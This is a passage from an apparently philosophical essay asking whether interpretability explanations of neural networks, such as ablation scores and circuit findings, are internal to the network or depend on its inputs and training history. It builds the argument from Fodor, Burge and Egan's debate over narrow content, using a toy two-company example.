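- **Population:** a researcher averages over a set of inputs, which may or may not be the inputs the network meets in use.
- **History:** training makes some inputs normal for the network and others strange.

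### The contrast a researcher chooses

In the linear example, the output is 2A + B. If A is 3, it raises the output by 6 compared with a value of 0 and lowers it by 4 compared with a value of 5. Both claims are true, regardless of which comparison interests a researcher more. Whether the component raises or lowers the output depends on the reference value, but once that value is specified, the answer is a matter of fact.

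The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Jonathan Schaffer have argued that causal claims in general involve a contrast, in which one value rather than another makes the difference to the effect. Jerry Fodor, who defended narrow explanations of the mind, used the same form. Baker (1994) reports in *Content and Context* that Fodor compared two causes by asking whether the first would have had the second's kind of effect if it had had the second's property instead of its own. People on both sides of the dispute over narrow explanation can therefore accept that causal claims are contrastive.

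It also makes no difference where the alternative value comes from. A researcher who types in a 5 gets the same output as one who copies a 5 from another prompt, whereas a bump on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito caused it. The explanation depends on the contrast because the contrast is part of the question. Once the question is set, the weights and the current input determine the answer, which would be the same for a duplicate network.

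Some causal claims don't need a particular contrast. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, apply James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. This holds even if nothing like that intervention usually happens. A is therefore a cause of the output even on inputs where it is always 3 and its resample score is 0.

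Being a cause in this sense is a narrow property, but researchers learn little from knowing that a component has it. A large enough change to almost any component of a transformer would alter the output slightly, so almost every component is a cause. The component described earlier, which has no effect until its value passes 5, also counts, even if no input ever raises its value that high. Researchers usually want to know how much a component matters, and for that they have to choose a contrast or average over many contrasts.

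### The population of inputs

An average depends on how common each input is. Whether this makes it environmental depends on what the researcher claims. Compare two statements about the component in the linear example:

- It would score 72 on inputs where A is 0 or 6 with equal chance.
- It scores 72 on the inputs this network meets.

The first is true of every network with the same weights, even one that has never received such an input, whereas the second could be true of one network and false of its duplicate. Claims about strength have the same two forms. An astronaut on the Moon may easily lift a weight that someone on Earth can't, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't make the astronaut stronger. To compare their strength, we have to compare what each could lift in the same place.

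Most published scores support only the first kind of statement. Wang and colleagues generated their IOI prompts from templates rather than collecting them from users of GPT-2 small. The circuit's score of 87% measures how the network responds to those prompts, and it would be the same if nobody had ever used the network for anything else. A researcher makes a claim about the environment when they use a score to show what matters in the network's ordinary work, for example by sampling real conversations. A researcher can also move from one kind of claim to the other by accident, because a short statement such as "head 9.9 is important" leaves out the prompts.

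### Two copies of one network

Suppose two companies run copies of the linear network. On the first company's inputs, A is always 3. On the second's, it is 0 or 6 with equal chance. Each company measures the component's importance by resample ablation, using its own inputs as both the test and the reference distribution.

| | Score on the first company's inputs | Score on the second company's inputs |
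|---|---|---|
| First company's copy | 0 | 72 |
| Second company's copy | 0 | 72 |

The first company reports a score of 0 and the second a score of 72, but the two rows are identical. If the companies swapped inputs, their scores would swap too.

The difference still matters to the companies. If the first company fixed the component at 3, its outputs would never change, but if the second did so, every output would be wrong by 6. "This company can do without the component" is therefore true and useful when said of the first company, but false of the second. The statement is wide because it concerns the company's inputs as well as the network.

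The population can also supply a contrast that nobody has stated. Suppose both copies receive an input on which A is 6, and both companies ask why the output was so high. At the first company A is normally 3, so the natural answer is that A was 6 rather than 3, which added 6 to the output. At the second company the only other value of A is 0, so the natural answer is that A was 6 rather than 0, which added 12. The answers differ even though every number in the two runs is the same. Once each company states its contrast, both answers are true of both copies.

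### What training history adds

Training affects a network's explanation in one obvious way, by producing its weights. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called SmartCredit that turns data about a bank's customers into credit scores. With a different training set, the same program could have developed other weights and predicted people's political affiliation or favourite films instead. The training data therefore helps cause the mechanism, but the mechanism is still internal, just as a cancer caused by radiation is still inside the body.

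History plays a different role when it defines which activations are normal. As the previous section showed, a state is off-distribution only relative to some set of natural inputs, and the training data are an obvious candidate. Suppose the two copies came from separate training runs, one on inputs where A was always 3 and the other on inputs where it was 0 or 6. (Because A never changed in the first run, training could not have determined how the output depends on A, so that run would have reached the same weights by luck.) Setting A to 6 is then off-distribution for the first network but not for the second. Yet changing A from 3 to 6 raises the output by 6 in both.

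If training defines what is normal, then "off-distribution activation" and "hidden pathway" are wide terms, because whether they apply depends partly on the network's past, while "raises the output by 6" is narrow. What the training data contained doesn't depend on which question researchers ask, but they still decide whether to use that data as their standard.

### Fodor's argument from causal powers

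The two copies have the same weights but differ in some of their wide properties. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether an explanation should take such properties into account. Hilary Putnam raised the question in 1975 with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that its lakes are filled with a different liquid, XYZ, that looks like water. Oscar, on Earth, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth. When they say "water", Oscar is talking about H₂O and his twin about XYZ. Many philosophers conclude that their thoughts are about different things too. This raises the question of whether psychology needs different explanations for the two when each asks for a glass of "water".

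Fodor held that they don't. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, examines the argument he gave in his book *Psychosemantics* (1987), which runs roughly as follows:

1. Science classifies things by their causal powers.
2. Two things have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in every context that the laws of nature allow.
3. A thing's causal powers depend on its own physical structure.
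4. Oscar and his twin have the same structure, so psychology should put their mental states in the same class.

Fodor supported this with a deliberately silly classification, in which every particle in the universe is an H-particle while a certain coin of his is heads up and a T-particle while it is tails up. He can reclassify every particle by turning over the coin, but none of them will behave any differently. He thought a psychology that distinguished Oscar from his twin would make the same mistake.

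This argument works better for networks than for people, because a network's weights determine what each copy would output for any input and any imposed value. The copies therefore match in every context, which makes steps 2 and 3 easy to grant. A follower of Fodor would still have to defend step 1 by showing that a good explanation of a network classifies its components only by their causal powers.

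Egan argues that science in general doesn't work like this. Geologists separate igneous from sedimentary rocks by their origin. If animals evolved that were identical to pterodactyls in everything but ancestry, biologists would call them a new species. In her view, the H-particle theory is faulty because it explains nothing beyond what ordinary physics already explains, and a classification by surroundings need not have this fault.

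By that standard, the companies' scores are better than the coin. The second company can learn from its score of 72 that its outputs depend heavily on the component. But anyone can calculate that score from one fact about the network (w is 2) and one fact about the company's inputs (the variance of A is 9), so it adds nothing to those two facts.

Fodor also accepted that some scientific categories depend on an object's surroundings. Segal's *Reference, Causal Powers, Unicorns and Chimeras* quotes Fodor's discussion of planets. Being a planet depends on orbiting a star, but it affects an object's path and therefore what the object can collide with. Fodor took this to be enough for a difference in causal powers, and Segal objects that internalism requires more.

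The planet example makes Fodor's argument awkward to apply to networks. Working for the second company affects what a copy does, because the component's contribution to the output switches between 0 and 12 instead of staying at 6. If affecting what something does is enough to change its causal powers, the two copies have different causal powers. If we instead compare the copies in the same context, their causal powers match. But by that test, a planet would also match an identical lump of rock outside any orbit, because the lump would follow the same path if someone put it in the planet's place.

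Baker argues that this problem is general, and that any principled rule that excludes environment-dependent thoughts from science would also exclude planets. Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation*, attributes the problem to an ambiguity in the term "causal powers", which sometimes covers an object's relations to other things and sometimes doesn't.

In 1991 Fodor added that a difference between two causes is a difference in causal powers only if its link to the difference in their effects is not a conceptual truth. Thoughts about water lead to searches for water, and thoughts about XYZ lead to searches for XYZ, but this is true only because of how we describe the searches. The difference between Oscar's thoughts and his twin's therefore fails the test.

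Baker replies with an example in which two duplicates appear on identical quiz shows in different communities. In the first community, "jade" covers the minerals jadeite and nephrite, as it does in English, while in the second it covers only jadeite. Each contestant sees a piece of nephrite and calls it jade, but only the one in the first community wins the prize. The difference in the word's meaning explains the different results, but nothing in the concept of a belief about jade implies winning a prize. The difference between the contestants' beliefs therefore passes Fodor's test.

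The difference between the companies' inputs also seems to pass Fodor's later test. It isn't true by definition that the output varies with A, since the output of a network with w = 0 wouldn't depend on A. Someone who wants to dismiss the companies' inputs as irrelevant therefore can't use this test and has to rely on the comparison across contexts. That comparison shows that the copies have the same mechanism, but not that the mechanism is the only thing we should explain.

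### Burge on normal environments

Tyler Burge, Fodor's main opponent on this question, accepts that "causation is local" in a passage that Egan quotes, but adds that the way we classify states may still presuppose facts about the surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example of a heart and a similar organ that pumps waste. Even if a surgeon could successfully swap them, it would be reasonable to classify them differently because they have different functions in their normal environments.

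Burge argued that psychologists already classify mental states like this. His main case was David Marr's theory of vision, which explains how the visual system works out three-dimensional shapes from flat images. An image never contains enough information for this, so the system relies on assumptions that are generally true of the world. For example, it assumes that a set of moving points belongs to a single rigid object whenever that is possible. Burge concluded that in a world with other regularities, the same activity in the eyes and nervous system would carry different information. Egan rejects his premise that Marr's theory is about what visual states represent.

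To apply Burge's reply to neural networks, someone would have to identify a normal environment and show that classifying components by it explains something. A normal environment is harder to identify for a network than for a heart, because the training data, the inputs from users and the prompts in a published study can all differ. Many studies of circuits use prompts that researchers wrote for the study, and there is no more reason to count these as the network's normal environment than any other text. Burge's argument therefore doesn't support treating a score on such prompts as a fact about the network's environment.

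The environment does help to explain why the procedure behind the IOI circuit succeeds. The procedure discards the repeated name and outputs the other one, which is the indirect object only if the repeated name belongs to the subject, as it does in all of Wang and colleagues' templates. We need this fact about the text to explain the procedure's success, just as Marr needed facts about solid objects. But we don't need it to explain how the network arrives at "Mary". The network would go through the same steps on the same prompt even if most English sentences were arranged differently and the procedure usually gave the wrong answer.

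Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) argues that psychologists can describe what they want to explain in terms of the environment and still explain it by internal states that they classify narrowly. This also answers an argument from the nature of mechanisms. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* notes that philosophers identify a mechanism partly by the phenomenon it produces. If the phenomenon is choosing the right name in English text, then English helps to determine which mechanism a researcher is talking about. But the heads in that mechanism would still have the same effects in a duplicate network that nobody used for English.

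Egan also gives an example similar to the two copies. A company builds identical answering machines and sells some to single people and one to the Isle of View Hotel. The machines all play the same sounds, which callers to a private line hear as "I love you" and callers to the hotel hear as its name. A linguist would classify the messages as different and an engineer would classify the machines as the same, and both would be right.

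Whether a researcher's label for a feature is correct may depend on facts outside the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the activity inside the network, from its content, which is what the activity represents, and leave open what gives a vehicle its content. Cappelen and Dever favour an externalist answer: SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of the system's causal history, including its training on human assessors' scores. Millière and Buckner summarise Harding's (2023) three conditions for activity to represent a feature: it must carry information about the feature, affect behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. The last condition requires a standard of correctness, which may come from outside the network.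 If so, "this neuron represents high credit risk" could be true of SmartCredit and false of a duplicate with a different history, even though patching the neuron would change both outputs by the same amount.

### What the three views imply about the two copies

If explanations are relative to an input distribution, the two companies are explaining different things. Under Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' definition of a behaviour, the companies' two datasets give two behaviours and therefore two explanations. But each explanation is true of both copies as long as it specifies its inputs. So an explanation can be relative to a distribution without being environmental. It is environmental only if it is about whatever inputs a particular copy receives.

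The copies pose a further problem for the view that one baseline is correct. The best constant for optimal ablation is 3 at both companies, but the squared change in the output is 0 at the first company and 36 at the second. Zero ablation gives 36 and 72. No choice of baseline makes the scores equal in general, because the test inputs differ. The two networks have the same weights and therefore the same mechanism, so someone who believes that a good baseline reveals the network's own mechanism can't also say that the score is the mechanism. They can still say that the score measures how much the mechanism contributes on a given population, and that some baselines measure this with less error than others.

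Internalists give both copies the same explanation, that each unit of A adds 2 to the output. Together with the companies' inputs, this explains both scores. For the linear network it is the best of the three answers, because it also predicts what would happen if the companies exchanged inputs. But it doesn't fully answer the first company's practical question of whether it needs the component, because that depends partly on the company's own data.

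### The explanation as a function from inputs to results

Internalists could also accept that results vary with the inputs, and say that the internal explanation is the function from inputs to results. Philosophers have described narrow content in a similar way. On this account, Oscar and his twin share a function from contexts to contents, which gives thoughts about H₂O on Earth and thoughts about XYZ on Twin Earth. In the linear example, the internalist's function is the earlier formula for a component's importance, given the means and variances of its values. Both copies have the same formula, and only the numbers that the companies put into it differ.

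Critics object that a function of this kind explains nothing until someone supplies a context. What Oscar and his twin share isn't yet a thought about any liquid, so it can't be true or false. Likewise, neither company can work out from the formula for importance alone whether it needs the component. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that writing out a whole language model as a giant mathematical function would not explain what it does in specific contexts.

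The function from distributions to scores also leaves out part of the mechanism. Only the square of w appears in the formula, so a component with w = −2 has the same function as one with w = 2, even though increasing A raises the output in one network and lowers it in the other. An internalist can avoid this problem by using the response function, which keeps the direction of every change. But this doesn't answer the main objection, because the response function also needs an input before it gives a result.

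A better answer is that what the copies share can explain some things without a context. Egan describes an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, in which we find a diary without knowing whether its author lived on Earth or Twin Earth. One entry says there will be no swimming today because the water is too rough. We understand why the author stayed on shore, and can predict what else she might do, without knowing which liquid she was looking at. Similarly, the fact that w is 2, unlike either company's score, explains why the output rises by 2 whenever A rises by 1, and why one component can score 0 at one company and 72 at another.

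Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, complain that Fodor underplays the attractions of narrow content. They find narrow content intuitively plausible because the contents of our thoughts seem to stay with us whatever causal environment we are in. Nobody can test this by moving Oscar to Twin Earth to see what his thoughts would be about, but researchers can test what stays the same in a network by running either copy on either company's inputs.

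This answer works because the linear network has a short rule that covers every input. Nobody has found one for GPT-2 small, so in practice a usable explanation of that model has to be limited to stated inputs. The explanation is therefore incomplete, but it would be equally true of a duplicate of the model that had never received those inputs.
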